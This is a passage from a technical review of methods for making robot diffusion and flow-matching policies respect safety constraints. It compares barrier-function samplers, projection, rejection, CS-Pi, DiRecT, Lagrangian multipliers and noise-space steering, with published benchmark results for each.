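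On LIBERO, they steered after every sampling step, and the main difficulty was predicting where the arm would go. The commanded movements in a chunk added up to a median displacement of 315 mm, but the controller moved the arm only 98 mm. Fitting a correction reduced the median error to 19 mm. Without it, the barrier would have been applied to a path the arm did not follow.

### Barrier conditions inside the sampler

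To give safety priority over imitation itself, an engineer can use the policy's own sampling step as the preferred direction. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, did this with control barrier functions, a tool from control theory. A barrier function b measures a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance, so it is zero or positive when the state is safe. The usual condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

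rate of change of b ≥ −ε · b.

With ε = 1 per second, a robot 10 cm from the boundary may approach it at up to 10 cm per second, and a robot 1 cm away at up to 1 cm per second, so neither crosses it. A robot already 5 cm inside the unsafe region must move out at 5 cm per second or faster.

Control engineers normally apply the condition as a robot moves. Xiao and colleagues apply it as the sampler denoises, treating each waypoint of the plan as an object that moves from noise to its final position. At every denoising step, they solve a quadratic programme, which here means finding the velocity u nearest to the policy's velocity v that satisfies the condition:

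u = v + μ · ∇b, with μ = max((−ε · b − v · ∇b) / ‖∇b‖², 0).

This is the dynamic-barrier formula with different inputs. Suppose the arm beside the box is on the safety boundary, the policy's step is (−2, 1), and the margin's gradient is (3, 1). Then μ is 0.5 and the corrected step is (−0.5, 1.5), which runs parallel to the boundary.

In the one-dimensional example, the arm is safe at offsets of 1 or more. The barrier and the policy balance at exactly 1 for any positive ε, because μ grows to match the policy's pull, however strong it is.

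### What the proofs guarantee

Xiao and colleagues prove that the denoised plan satisfies the constraints "with almost probability 1". A waypoint that starts in the safe set stays there, but waypoints start as random noise, so many begin outside it. For those, the proof with the linear condition above shows that the violation shrinks at least exponentially. If ε times the duration of sampling is 5, up to 0.7% of the original violation can remain at the end.

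Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, object that barrier methods assume a safe starting point, which sampling from noise does not guarantee. SafeDiffuser's proof considers an unsafe start, but its exponential bound on the violation never reaches zero. Dai and colleagues' method, SafeFlow, fixes this with a coefficient that grows without limit as sampling ends. For example, if the coefficient is 1 / (1 − t), a violation of size V shrinks to at most V · (1 − t), which is zero at t = 1.

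Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, use a different condition to reach the safe set before sampling ends. For a violation V, the required rate of recovery is ε · Vᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, so the rate falls more slowly than the violation. An initial violation V then disappears within V¹⁻ᵖ / (ε(1 − p)). With ε = 4 and p = 0.5, a violation of 1 disappears by t = 0.5.

The paper's maze settings are ε = 0.5 and p = 0.9. For a violation of 1, these give a time bound of 20, but sampling time runs only from 0 to 1. All the final paths in the main test were safe, so the implementation may measure time differently, but the published bound doesn't explain why they were safe. In a sweep of 30 settings, only two left any violation, and both used the smallest ε tested.

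All three guarantees require a margin function that is differentiable and describes the real obstacle. The proofs also treat sampling as continuous, but a real sampler takes a limited number of steps. With several obstacles, there must be a single direction that satisfies every condition.

Two groups report conflicting safety results for SafeDiffuser. In Dai and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 trials per method, SafeFlow's plans never collided, while SafeDiffuser's three variants avoided collisions in only 5% to 16% of planar navigation trials and 39% to 69% of robot arm trials. In Yang and colleagues' maze, two of the same three variants never violated a constraint, and the third did so only slightly. Each group ran SafeDiffuser on its own tasks, and neither explains the difference. The barrier coefficient and the step size could both affect the result.

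### How samples get stuck at an obstacle

A barrier can also cause a waypoint to stall, although on the safe side of the boundary. Suppose a waypoint has reached the edge of an obstacle and the policy's step points straight through to the other side. The correction removes the entire step, so the waypoint stays where it is. Without the correction, the waypoint might have passed harmlessly through the obstacle while it was still noise, because only its final position matters.

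Neighbouring waypoints start sampling at unrelated random positions, and the barrier corrects each one separately. It may push one to the left edge of an obstacle and the next to the right edge. Later denoising steps pull the two waypoints toward each other, but the obstacle blocks them. The finished plan contains a jump that no robot can make, even though every waypoint is safe. Yang and colleagues call this a local trap, and count one whenever the distance between successive waypoints exceeds a threshold.

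Xiao and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed two variants. One lets waypoints break the barrier condition early in sampling, with a penalty, and gradually removes this allowance. The other starts with a looser boundary and tightens it until it matches the real one.

SafeFlowMatcher avoids most traps by delaying the safety barrier. It first runs the flow model without any safety condition, usually in a single large step, to get a rough but connected path. It then refines that path with the barrier active while the policy's velocity fades to zero. Because neighbouring waypoints are already close together when the barrier first acts, the barrier tends to push them in the same direction.

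Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 plans each, in a maze with two added obstacles. A positive margin means no waypoint in any plan was inside an obstacle, and the score is higher when the robot reaches the goal sooner.

| Method | Worst margin | Plans with a trap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no safety condition | −0.825 | 0% | 1.572 |
| Classifier guidance | −0.999 | 100% | 0.505 |
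| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.010 | 100% | 1.435 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed early | 0.010 | 72% | 1.442 |
| SafeDiffuser, tightening boundary | −0.003 | 69% | 1.506 |
| Flow model, barrier throughout, relaxed early | 0.010 | 12% | 1.401 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.632 |

With six obstacles, all 100 plans from the tested version of SafeDiffuser got trapped, while none of SafeFlowMatcher's did. However, with only four correction steps in the two-obstacle maze, 17% of SafeFlowMatcher's plans met the definition of a trap. These plans oscillated slightly near an obstacle but still reached the goal. When a general-purpose solver replaced the exact formula, the trap rate was 0% with 16 or 32 correction steps but 13% with 256.

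The trap rate also overstates the practical harm. One variant that applied the barrier throughout a faster diffusion sampler had traps in every plan but scored 1.575, compared with 1.565 for the same sampler without a barrier. Apparently, a robot can often get past a jump in the plan and continue to the goal.

### Whether safe plans are plausible

These guarantees do not cover plausibility. The quadratic programme keeps each step as close as possible to the policy's, which in simple cases is enough to keep the samples plausible. In the one-dimensional example, the barrier moves an unsafe sample to an offset of 1, the most probable safe action under the policy. However, this reduces variety, because nearly all the samples end up at the same offset, whereas discarding the unsafe ones would leave a spread of offsets.

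The objection can hold in the two-mode example. The robot has learned to pass a pillar at offsets near −1 or 1, and the pillar covers offsets from −0.4 to 0.4. Suppose a new hazard covers −1.6 to −0.2, and only the hazard has a barrier. A sample at −0.8 is slightly nearer the hazard's right-hand edge, so the barrier moves it to −0.2 and holds it there against the policy's pull. The resulting action satisfies the guarantee but sends the robot into the pillar. The policy's probability density at that offset is about 1/170 of its peak, but the constraint does not depend on the density.

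Similarly, in the maze tests in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, SafeDiffuser's plans avoided the hazard, but the robot hit the maze's walls more often than it did without correction.

Yang and colleagues used the energy distance to measure how far each safety method moved the distribution of plans. This metric compares the average gap between corrected and uncorrected plans with the gaps within each group, and is zero when the two distributions match. The distance was 0.061 for SafeFlowMatcher, 0.097 for a flow model with the barrier active throughout, and 0.229 for SafeDiffuser. SafeDiffuser also shifted parts of the path far from any violation, because changes to noisy waypoints affected the policy's later predictions. SafeFlowMatcher left those parts almost unchanged.

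This supports acting late, but it measures plausibility only indirectly, because any method that avoids an obstacle has to change the distribution. A stricter test would compare the corrected plans with uncorrected plans that happen to be safe. SafeFlowMatcher's baseline was also its own two-stage procedure without the barrier, so the comparison does not measure any drift from the procedure itself.

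Dai and colleagues compared the final positions of the generated plans with those in the training data. Adding the barrier raised the flow model's Kullback–Leibler divergence only from 0.0265 to 0.0291 in navigation, but from 0.0227 to 0.0612 with the arm. The divergence does not measure changes to the route, the part of a plan that an obstacle is most likely to distort.

### From safe waypoints to safe driving

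A plan can also have safe waypoints that a vehicle can't follow. Ku and Lyu (2026) point out in *PC-Diffuser* that a barrier applied during denoising controls how the plan changes from one sampling step to the next, not how the car moves along it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that a lower-level controller could keep the robot safe between waypoints.

PC-Diffuser instead corrects the planned motion at each denoising step. It takes the policy's clean-action estimate and simulates a car following that path. It keeps the steering that the path requires and changes only the speed, choosing the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies a barrier constraint on the distance to other vehicles. It then adds noise to the corrected plan and returns it to the sampler, so later denoising steps can adapt to the correction.

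Ku and Lyu prove that a suitable speed always exists for a car that starts in the safe set, because a speed of zero satisfies the condition. But the proof covers only the car's own motion and assumes the car can stop instantly. Another vehicle can still hit a stopped car, and a real car needs room to brake.

They tested the method on the 68 nuPlan scenarios in which Zheng and colleagues' driving planner had collided.

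| Method | Scenarios with a collision | Driving score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Classifier guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 78.6–88.6% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Barrier in a separate trajectory optimiser | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |

Classifier guidance therefore prevented only about a quarter of the collisions in these difficult scenes. SafeDiffuser did no better, despite its guarantee. In one left turn across traffic, SafeDiffuser produced a path that no car could drive. The separate optimiser produced a drivable path that swerved into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited for the traffic and then turned.

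Keeping the plan drivable mattered most. When Ku and Lyu replaced the simulated car with a simpler rule that ignored vehicle dynamics, collisions rose from 10.3% to 21.3%. When they corrected only the final plan instead of every denoising step, collisions rose to 16.9%. The repeated corrections made the planner five times slower than the original, at about two plans per second. On nuPlan's standard test scenes, the driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, so the added caution did not worsen ordinary driving overall.

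In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) also combine barriers with a model of the robot's motion. Barriers guide the denoising, and at each step an optimiser refines the trajectory while respecting the robot's dynamics. The team reports better safety and task success than earlier methods in four simulated robot-arm scenarios, and also tested the method on a real arm. Zhang and colleagues instead apply a barrier to a behaviour latent, a small input that determines how the policy does the task.

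PC-Diffuser stays close to the policy because it changes only the speed, never the route. This works well in traffic, where waiting often removes the danger. It would not help the arm reach the mug, because the box on the left-hand route does not move and the arm would stop in front of it.

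## Constraining the finished action

An arm that stops in front of the box needs another route, and the policy may already have learned one. The right-hand curve to the mug was in the demonstrations. A sampler would find it by drawing from the policy's own distribution with the unsafe actions removed:

q(a) = p(a) / P(safe) if a is in the safe set, and 0 otherwise.

Safe actions keep their relative probabilities under the policy, and unsafe actions are ruled out however plausible they are. The definition contains no reward gradient. It depends only on whether the finished action is safe, a yes-or-no result that a collision checker can provide.

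### Rejection and projection

Rejection sampling draws from this distribution exactly. The sampler produces a finished action, checks it, and starts again from fresh noise if the action is unsafe. Every action it accepts is one the policy would have produced anyway. In the one-dimensional example, only 2.3% of the policy's actions clear the box, so finding a safe one takes about 44 draws on average, and 100 draws still fail to produce one a tenth of the time. At a tenth of a second per draw, 44 draws take more than four seconds unless the computer runs them in parallel.

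Projection draws one action from the policy and moves it to the nearest point in the safe set. This takes little compute, and the result is safe if the projection is exact. But nearness is measured by straight-line distance, which has no fixed relation to an action's probability under the policy. For example, when a hazard covered the whole left-hand route past the pillar, the nearest action outside the hazard was inside the pillar.

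Bhattacharya and colleagues tested rejection and projection on taking a cube from a shelf. Rejection with up to 100 draws used 8,745 network evaluations per run, compared with 240 for the unguided policy, and the arm still collided in 38.7% of runs. Projection cut collisions to 6.0% of runs with no extra evaluations, but the arm then reached its goal in only 58.7% of runs, compared with 75.3% without correction.

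### Running the policy again from the projection

Their own method, CS-Pi, uses the projected action as a starting point for another draw:

1. Draw a finished action â from the policy.
2. Find the nearest safe action c, and the distance δ between â and c.
3. If δ is within a small tolerance, execute â.
4. Otherwise, mix c with fresh Gaussian noise z to get n · c + (1 − n) · z, where n = k / (k + δ).
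5. Run the unchanged policy from time n to time 1 to get a new â, and go back to step 2.

The mixture in step 4 has the same form as the noisy actions in flow-matching training, so the policy can continue from it as if it were partway through an ordinary draw. A larger correction adds more noise, so the policy can change the action more. If no draw is safe after a set number of rounds, the sampler can project the last one and execute the result.

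The pillar example shows how an action can change mode. A draw at −0.8, inside the new hazard, projects to −0.2, a distance of 0.6. With k = 0.6, n is 0.5, and the mixture is −0.1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy's modes at −1 and 1 are symmetric, so it takes any positive mixture to the right-hand mode. The mixture is positive about 42% of the time. Otherwise the action usually lands in the hazard again and the loop repeats.

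The parameter k interpolates between the two older methods. As k approaches zero, so does n, and each round becomes a fresh draw from pure noise, as in rejection. As k grows, n approaches 1 and the policy returns the projected action almost unchanged. In the pillar example, raising k from 0.6 to 6 lowers the first-round chance of crossing to the right from 42% to about 2%.

Bhattacharya and colleagues derive that, for a single round, the next draw follows the policy's distribution multiplied by a bell curve with standard deviation δ / k, centred near c. The derivation assumes that the policy samples at random from the finished actions that the mixture could become, but their sampler follows a deterministic path. They do not prove that repeated rounds converge. In the narrowest layout of their planar task, the average distance to the safe set fell from 4.1 to 2.9 and then stopped falling.

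### How CS-Pi compares

The table gives the percentage of runs that were both safe and successful. SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher are the barrier samplers from the previous section.

| Task | Gradient guidance | Rejection | Projection | SafeDiffuser | SafeFlowMatcher | CS-Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar navigation | 67.2 | 79.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 45.2 | 99.0 |
| Cube from a shelf | 32.0 | 34.7 | 55.3 | 13.3 | 44.7 | 81.3 |
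| Arm among 10 spheres | 23.6 | 56.7 | 88.2 | 36.4 | 61.8 | 99.9 |
| Arm among 16 spheres | 4.7 | 14.1 | 62.1 | 7.4 | 21.9 | 91.8 |
| Real arm, apple to plate | 25 | – | 40 | – | – | 55 |

On the planar task, CS-Pi had no advantage in safety. SafeDiffuser was safe and successful in every run and used about a third as many network evaluations as CS-Pi. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured plausibility by the share of runs that stayed entirely within the area the demonstrations covered, which was 86% for CS-Pi, 83% for SafeDiffuser and 64% for projection.

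The methods differed more clearly on the shelf task. CS-Pi reached its goal in 84.7% of runs, more often than the unguided policy, and collided in 3.3%. Part of its lead came from the final projection, which no baseline had as a fallback. Without it, CS-Pi's safe success rate was 74.0%, still well above the 55.3% for projection alone. Four repeat evaluations with the same k averaged 75.8%, so the headline safe success rate of 81.3% is probably a little high.

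The real-arm results come from 20 trials per method. CS-Pi succeeded in 11, projection in 8 and gradient guidance in 5, so the lead over projection is only three trials. About 74% of the policy's first draws were already safe, and the loop found a safe draw for another 21%. The final projection handled the remaining 5%, but it was only approximate and left a median overlap of 9.7 mm with an obstacle. The arm also stopped about 50 mm short of each commanded point, so even a collision-free plan could end in contact.

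The best evidence for mode changes comes from a separate test in which Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a policy on two equal modes and covered one of them with a disc. Of the 241 draws that landed in the covered mode, CS-Pi moved 85.9% to the other mode, and rejection moved 92.5%. Projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher (with its published settings) moved none, although all their actions were safe. CS-Pi used as many network evaluations as rejection here, because about half of the policy's draws were already safe.

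Mode changes probably explain less of the result on the shelf. With k = 50, the average n in the first round was 0.994, so noise made up 0.6% of the mixture and each draw stayed close to the projection. The policy seems to have repaired the projected action locally instead of choosing another route. On the planar task, replacing the fresh noise with zeros worked about equally well, which also suggests the randomness mattered little there.

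### Adding a preference

A safe set cannot express a preference, such as keeping the gripper pointing down. For a cost L, CS-Pi replaces the projection with the action x that minimises

L(x) + ‖x − â‖² / (2β),

where β sets how far the action may move to lower the cost. An engineer can apply this step first and the safety projection second, which gives safety the last word without a weight between the two.

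On the planar task with a preferred height, this met both requirements in all 150 action chunks at three of the six values of k in the main comparison. Gradient guidance had not met both in any chunk at any strength. On the reaching task with the gripper held downward, success rose to 65.6%, from 6.7% with the best guidance setting, and the arm still reached its target position in 98.9% of attempts. However, only the gripper's motion was plausible, because the peak acceleration of the joints was about 14 times that of the unguided policy.

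CS-Pi needs a way to find the nearest safe action, which can be slow for complicated shapes. A shelf run took 76 seconds of computation with CS-Pi, compared with 49 for projection and 22 for gradient guidance. CS-Pi also checks one chunk at a time, so it can choose a safe chunk that leads to a dead end.

### Constraining only the last sample

CS-Pi corrects an action after the policy has finished it, while projected diffusion projects the noisy sample onto the safe set after every denoising step. But a noisy version of a safe action often lies outside the safe set. In the one-dimensional example, an offset of 1.2 is safe, yet at t = 0.1 a flow model represents it as 0.12 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. About 84% of those noisy values are below the boundary at 1, and projection would move all of them even though the action is already safe. *Integration Matters* (2026) also notes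 that repeatedly projecting noisy samples can distort the denoising path.

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, require only the last sample to be safe. They start from an ideal problem: find the smallest total push during sampling that makes the finished action safe. Solving it exactly would mean optimising over every remaining denoising step at once, so DiRecT solves a simpler problem at each step. It takes an ordinary denoising step and computes the clean-action estimate e. It then finds the safe action x that minimises

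λ · C(x) + κ · ‖x − e‖²,

where C is an optional cost, such as time to the goal, λ is its weight, and κ follows from the noise schedule. Finally, it shifts the noisy sample by α · (x − e), where α is the factor that multiplies the clean action in the noisy sample. This factor is small early in sampling, when the estimate is least reliable, and close to 1 at the end. The last step returns x itself.

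The final action is guaranteed to be safe whenever the solver finds a safe solution at the last step. A single projection at the end gives the same guarantee, so any benefit of the earlier steps must be in the quality of the action.

Giaretta and colleagues ran each method 100 times in two mazes with added obstacles and on a simulated arm. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot executed its plan without a violation.

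| Method | Maze, broad | Maze, narrow | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient guidance | 4 | 0 | 88 |
| Projection at every step | 22 | 78 | 77 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| DiRecT | 97 | 94 | 100 |

In the narrow maze, projection at every step usually kept the robot safe, but the robot made little progress. Its normalised score was 0.16, compared with 1.60 for the unsteered planner and 1.62 for DiRecT. On the arm, gradient guidance reached the target in 98% of runs and was safe in 88%.

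DiRecT still depends on the clean-action estimate. If the estimate falls between two modes, the nearest safe action may be in neither, although later steps can correct this as the policy's output converges on one route. The solver is also slow when the constraints are complicated. DiRecT took 98 seconds per plan in the narrow maze, where the constraints included a model of the robot's motion, compared with 0.7 seconds on the arm.

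### Letting the constraint set the weight

An engineer who prefers to keep the weighted sum can let the constraint choose the weight. Let g(a) measure how far an action violates a requirement, with negative values for actions that have room to spare. The task is to find the distribution q that stays as close as possible to the policy p while keeping the average of g at or below zero:

minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to E[g(a)] ≤ 0,

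where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The standard method adds λ · E[g(a)] to the divergence, with λ ≥ 0. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the best q is proportional to p(a) · exp(−λ · g(a)), which is the tilted distribution with −g as the reward and λ as the guidance weight. The method then adjusts λ, raising it while the average violation is positive and lowering it otherwise, but never below zero.

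Suppose the arm's average offset has to be at least 1, so g(a) = 1 − a. The multiplier settles at 4 where the policy's standard deviation is 0.5, and at 16 where it is 0.25. An engineer would otherwise have to find these weights by hand for the two states.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, built this into the denoising steps of a pretrained planner. They compared three updates:

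- The projected update takes an ordinary denoising step and moves the noisy plan to the nearest one that meets the constraint.
- The primal-dual update adds −λ · ∇g to the policy's score at each step, then changes λ by a small multiple of the average violation.
- The augmented Lagrangian update uses λ + ρ · E[g] as the weight, or zero if that is negative, and keeps the result as the next λ. The factor ρ grows during sampling, so the weight responds to a violation at once instead of building up slowly.

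The primal-dual update provably converges to a local solution as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. In practice, the multiplier has to reach the right weight within the sampler's limited number of steps, while it is already being used to correct the plan.

The approximate updates came close to the exact one with much less computation. In the smaller of two mazes, the total violation per plan averaged 7.3 without steering, 0.013 with the primal-dual update, 0.002 with the augmented Lagrangian, and zero with projection or SafeDiffuser. A primal-dual step took 1.7 milliseconds, almost the same as an unsteered one, compared with 10.7 for projection and 121 for SafeDiffuser.

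Safer plans did not always produce safer motion. When a rolling ball had to avoid a moving obstacle, the violation rate during execution was 37.7% without steering, 25.8% with projection, 2.2% with the primal-dual update and 1.6% with the augmented Lagrangian. A separate network converted each planned movement into an action. Zhang and colleagues attribute a similar gap on a swimming robot to plans that stayed closer to the demonstrations, for which this network was more reliable. On a hopping robot, projection and the augmented Lagrangian reduced violations during execution by similar amounts. Each result is an average over only ten environments.

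Multipliers did less well in other tests. In Giaretta and colleagues' comparison, an augmented Lagrangian sampler avoided violations in 8% and 0% of the maze runs and 22% of the arm runs. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that several primal-dual methods earned high rewards during training but violated their constraints substantially, and interprets this as a sign that the multipliers had not settled.

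### A limit on the average or on every action

With a multiplier of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the arm's average offset meets the requirement, but half of its actions are still unsafe. The multiplier enforces a constraint on the average offset, so actions that clear the box with room to spare compensate for those that hit it.

To rule this out, an engineer can replace g with max(0, g), which is positive for violations and zero for safe actions. Its average is zero only if violations have probability zero. But under a Gaussian policy, some samples are unsafe at any finite weight, so the multiplier would keep rising. Zhang and colleagues suggest g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) as a smooth substitute. This function is slightly negative for safe actions, so they can still offset some violations. A violation of 0.25 contributes 0.14 and a margin of 1 contributes −0.27, so equal numbers of the two would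 satisfy the constraint.

A limit on the average makes more sense when an operator cares about the rate of harm over many uses. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) steers an unchanged language model with one network that scores how helpful a response is and another that scores how harmful it is. The method, LARA, maximises average helpfulness, with a penalty for departing from the original model, while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit.

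The problem reduces to finding a single multiplier, λ. The average harm under the tilted distribution never rises as λ grows, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. LARA estimates the averages from several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set. It then generates several candidate responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm.

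In tests on two models with about three billion parameters each, multipliers smaller than the fitted one led to harm above the limit, while larger ones met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For the Llama model, the fitted value was 0.6. When separate networks scored the responses, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model, did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, changing the multiplier made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring networks.

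The method also works less well during generation. Several samplers apply the same combined score to each new token, but the limit applies to complete responses, so the fitted multiplier is only a heuristic at this stage. These samplers produced less helpful responses than the original model. The difficulty is similar to that of scoring a noisy action, since the score for an unfinished output has to reflect what it might become.

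LARA uses one multiplier for all prompts, so it can meet its limit on average while some responses are very harmful. It also depends on the calibration prompts resembling the ones people later send. The average over a thousand movements is usually the wrong thing to control for a robot arm next to a person.

### Separate channels for cost and reward

Safety and reward can also enter the sampler in different ways. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a target distribution with three factors: the planner's probability, a condition that the trajectory's total cost be at most l, and the exponential of a weighted reward. A sampler can follow the reward's gradient, but the cost condition is either met or broken, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary.

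They therefore make the cost limit an input to the planner. During training, the network learns which trajectories in the data stayed within each limit. At run time, the sampler computes one score with the limit and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

score = (1 + w) · s(a, l) − w · s(a) + λ · ∇R(a),

where w sets the strength of the cost limit and λ the strength of the learned reward R. The first two terms are classifier-free guidance, the method that image generators use to follow a text prompt.

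The reward gradient can still steer the sampler back toward unsafe trajectories. In recorded data, the trajectories with the highest rewards are often the riskiest, so a reward network trained on them learns to favour risk. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the recorded reward of any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which a robot executes before it plans again. The penalty is large enough to rank every such trajectory below all the others. This removes much of the conflict from the reward before sampling begins.

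On a benchmark of 38 simulated driving and locomotion tasks, the method kept the average cost within a strict limit on 36, compared with 27 for the best of seven earlier methods. On 21 tasks, the method had the highest reward among those that met the limit. Costs were averaged over 60 episodes, so single episodes could exceed the limit.

Swapping the two channels gives the clearest evidence for the division of roles. When Chen and colleagues conditioned the planner on reward and followed a gradient to reduce cost, the average cost exceeded the limit on all five tasks they tried, by 11% to a factor of nine. This is partly due to a poor cost gradient, because their cost network's predictions had a weak and unstable correlation with the true cost.

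The results still depend on the weights. On the driving tasks, with w = 1, increasing λ from 0.04 to 0.08 raised the average cost from 0.78 to 1.84 times the limit, while any w of 2 or more kept it within the limit. The method also requires training data in which the relevant costs occur, so an operator can change how much risk the planner may take but cannot add a box that the data never contained.

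### Training the constraint into the policy

All these samplers need the obstacles' positions each time they run, which may require extra cameras or object tracking. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a policy to reproduce the effect of guidance. The target for each noisy action is the policy's own noise prediction, corrected by the weighted gradient of a safety cost. Training requires object positions and the policy's own attempts at the task, but no demonstrations or task rewards. After training, the policy acts without the cost function.

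The targets come from the weighted sum whose failures are described at the start of this discussion. Wu and colleagues call the weights Lagrange multipliers but choose them by grid search and keep them fixed. They include the safety gradient in the targets only at the lowest 3% of noise levels, where the clean-action estimate is most accurate.

Their main addition is a schedule that raises the weights gradually. At each stage, the policy attempts the tasks, learns the slightly stronger correction, and becomes the starting point for the next stage. They prove that, with ideal training, the divergence between successive policies is at most the increase in strength multiplied by the range of the total weighted cost. Ten equal stages would therefore each allow a tenth of the full shift. When they applied the full strength at once, the policy drifted into states it had never seen and lost much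 of its ability to do the task, with no demonstrations available to bring it back.

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on seven simulated two-armed tasks with four pretrained policies. For *Diffusion Policy*, average task success rose from 45% to 73% and the share of safe runs from 41% to 65%. For π₀.₅, a large general-purpose policy, success rose from 56% to 81% and safe runs from 37% to 62%. On four real tasks, including fitting a heat sink to a graphics card, they report gains of 36.0% in safety and 36.8% in task progress.

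Safety and success rose together because the constraints penalised actions that also cause the task to fail: poking an object with the gripper, approaching it out of line, and holding it at the wrong angle. The tests did not include a box across the usual route, which would make safety and success conflict. More than a third of the simulated runs were still unsafe after training.

Training loses the main advantage of steering at run time, because each new requirement means another round of training. It is better suited to hazards present in every run, such as spilling water or crushing an egg, than to new obstacles, such as a box left on the table.

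## Choosing which part of the policy or action to steer

When a box blocks the left-hand route, the policy can already fetch the mug from the right, but the reward gradient does not point toward that option. An engineer can avoid some of the conflict between imitation and safety by steering where a small change selects a safe behaviour that the policy already represents, and leaving alone the parts of the policy or action where steering would work against what the policy has learned. The engineer may steer through the policy's input, at certain sampling steps or moments in a task, along one of several reward directions, or in certain layers of the network.

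### Searching the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, a policy is a fixed function that turns starting noise x into an action a. Steering can change x and leave the function alone. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the noise, a small step of size η up the reward gradient in noise space changes the action by

η · J · Jᵀ · ∇r(a).

The factor J · Jᵀ amplifies a push in directions where the noise strongly affects the action and nearly cancels it where the noise has little effect. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, the factor equals σ², so steering moves the arm easily where the demonstrators differed and barely where they agreed.

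Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, search the noise in this way every time the robot plans. Their method, INSPO, uses a policy that turns noise into an action chunk in one network evaluation. Such a policy has no intermediate steps at which to add guidance, but each step of the search is cheap. The search minimises

Σⱼ max(λⱼ · cⱼ(a), 0) + λᵣ · (‖x‖² / n − 1)²,

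where cⱼ is positive when the action breaks constraint j, λⱼ and λᵣ are weights, and n is the number of noise coordinates. The last term keeps the noise near its usual length, √n.

INSPO runs gradient descent on 8 to 32 noise samples at once. After the first plan, half of them come from the previous plan and half are fresh. After a minimum number of steps, the search stops as soon as one sample gives a safe action over the part of the chunk that the robot will execute before replanning. If several samples qualify, INSPO picks the one whose noise has moved least, so safety takes priority in the final choice even though the objective is a weighted sum.

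The table shows the most successful setting of each method on three simulated tasks. Push-T, the block-pushing task, gives a score out of 100 instead of a success rate, and any violation counts as a failure.

| Task | Method | Success or score | Episodes with a violation | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, two obstacles | Gradient guidance | 65.7 | 2% | 0.89 |
| | Projection | 46.6 | 28% | 0.01 |
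| | INSPO | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Moving a can upright past an obstacle | Gradient guidance | 90 | 6% | 1.16 |
| | Projection | 90 | 8% | 0.02 |
| | INSPO | 90 | 0% | 0.04 |
| Ten household tasks, moving obstacle | Gradient guidance | 60 | 18% | 0.57 |
| | Projection | 60 | 14% | 2.22 |
| | INSPO | 86 | 2% | 0.43 |

Guidance needs a policy with several sampling steps, while INSPO steered a one-step policy, so the table compares combinations of policy and steering method. On Push-T without obstacles, the policy used for guidance scored 92.3 and INSPO's scored 81.0, so INSPO kept more of its policy's performance. On a real arm lifting a block past an obstacle, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, picking the best of 32 random samples succeeded in 4, and the unsteered policy succeeded in 2.

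### Why noise steering can still give implausible actions

A noise vector of the usual length can lie far outside what the policy has learned to handle. Suppose one of 112 noise coordinates sets the arm's sideways offset, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A search can raise that coordinate to 8 and shrink the others to keep the total length at √112. The length penalty is zero, but the offset is 40 cm, eight standard deviations from the arm's usual line. The network almost never received such an input in training, so the rest of the movement may be wrong too.

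If a policy has two modes, even the most probable noise value can produce an implausible action. For example, the robot passes a pillar at offsets near −1 or 1, and the pillar covers −0.4 to 0.4. In one dimension, a flow policy preserves the order of noise values, so negative noise leads to the left-hand mode and positive noise to the right-hand one. Noise values within about 0.01 of zero map to offsets across the whole width of the pillar, and zero, the most probable value, sends the robot into the pillar's centre.

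The same stretching helps a search change modes. The pillar is 0.8 wide in action space but only about 0.02 wide in noise space, so a search with ordinary step sizes will usually jump over it. When a hazard covered the left-hand route, projection moved a draw from −0.8 to −0.2, which is inside the pillar, and left it there. A further step of about 0.01 in noise space takes the robot past the pillar to the right-hand side.

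### Learning how to set the noise

*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* replaces the search with a trained network that shifts the noise by a limited amount. This takes little computation at run time, but the network has to learn from many simulated attempts for each new reward. In one test on a real robot arm, the reward gave 1 for success and subtracted 0.5 for a collision and a small amount for distance from the target. Successes rose from 2 to 8 out of 10 trials. The method still uses a weighted sum of safety and success, but places it inside the reward.

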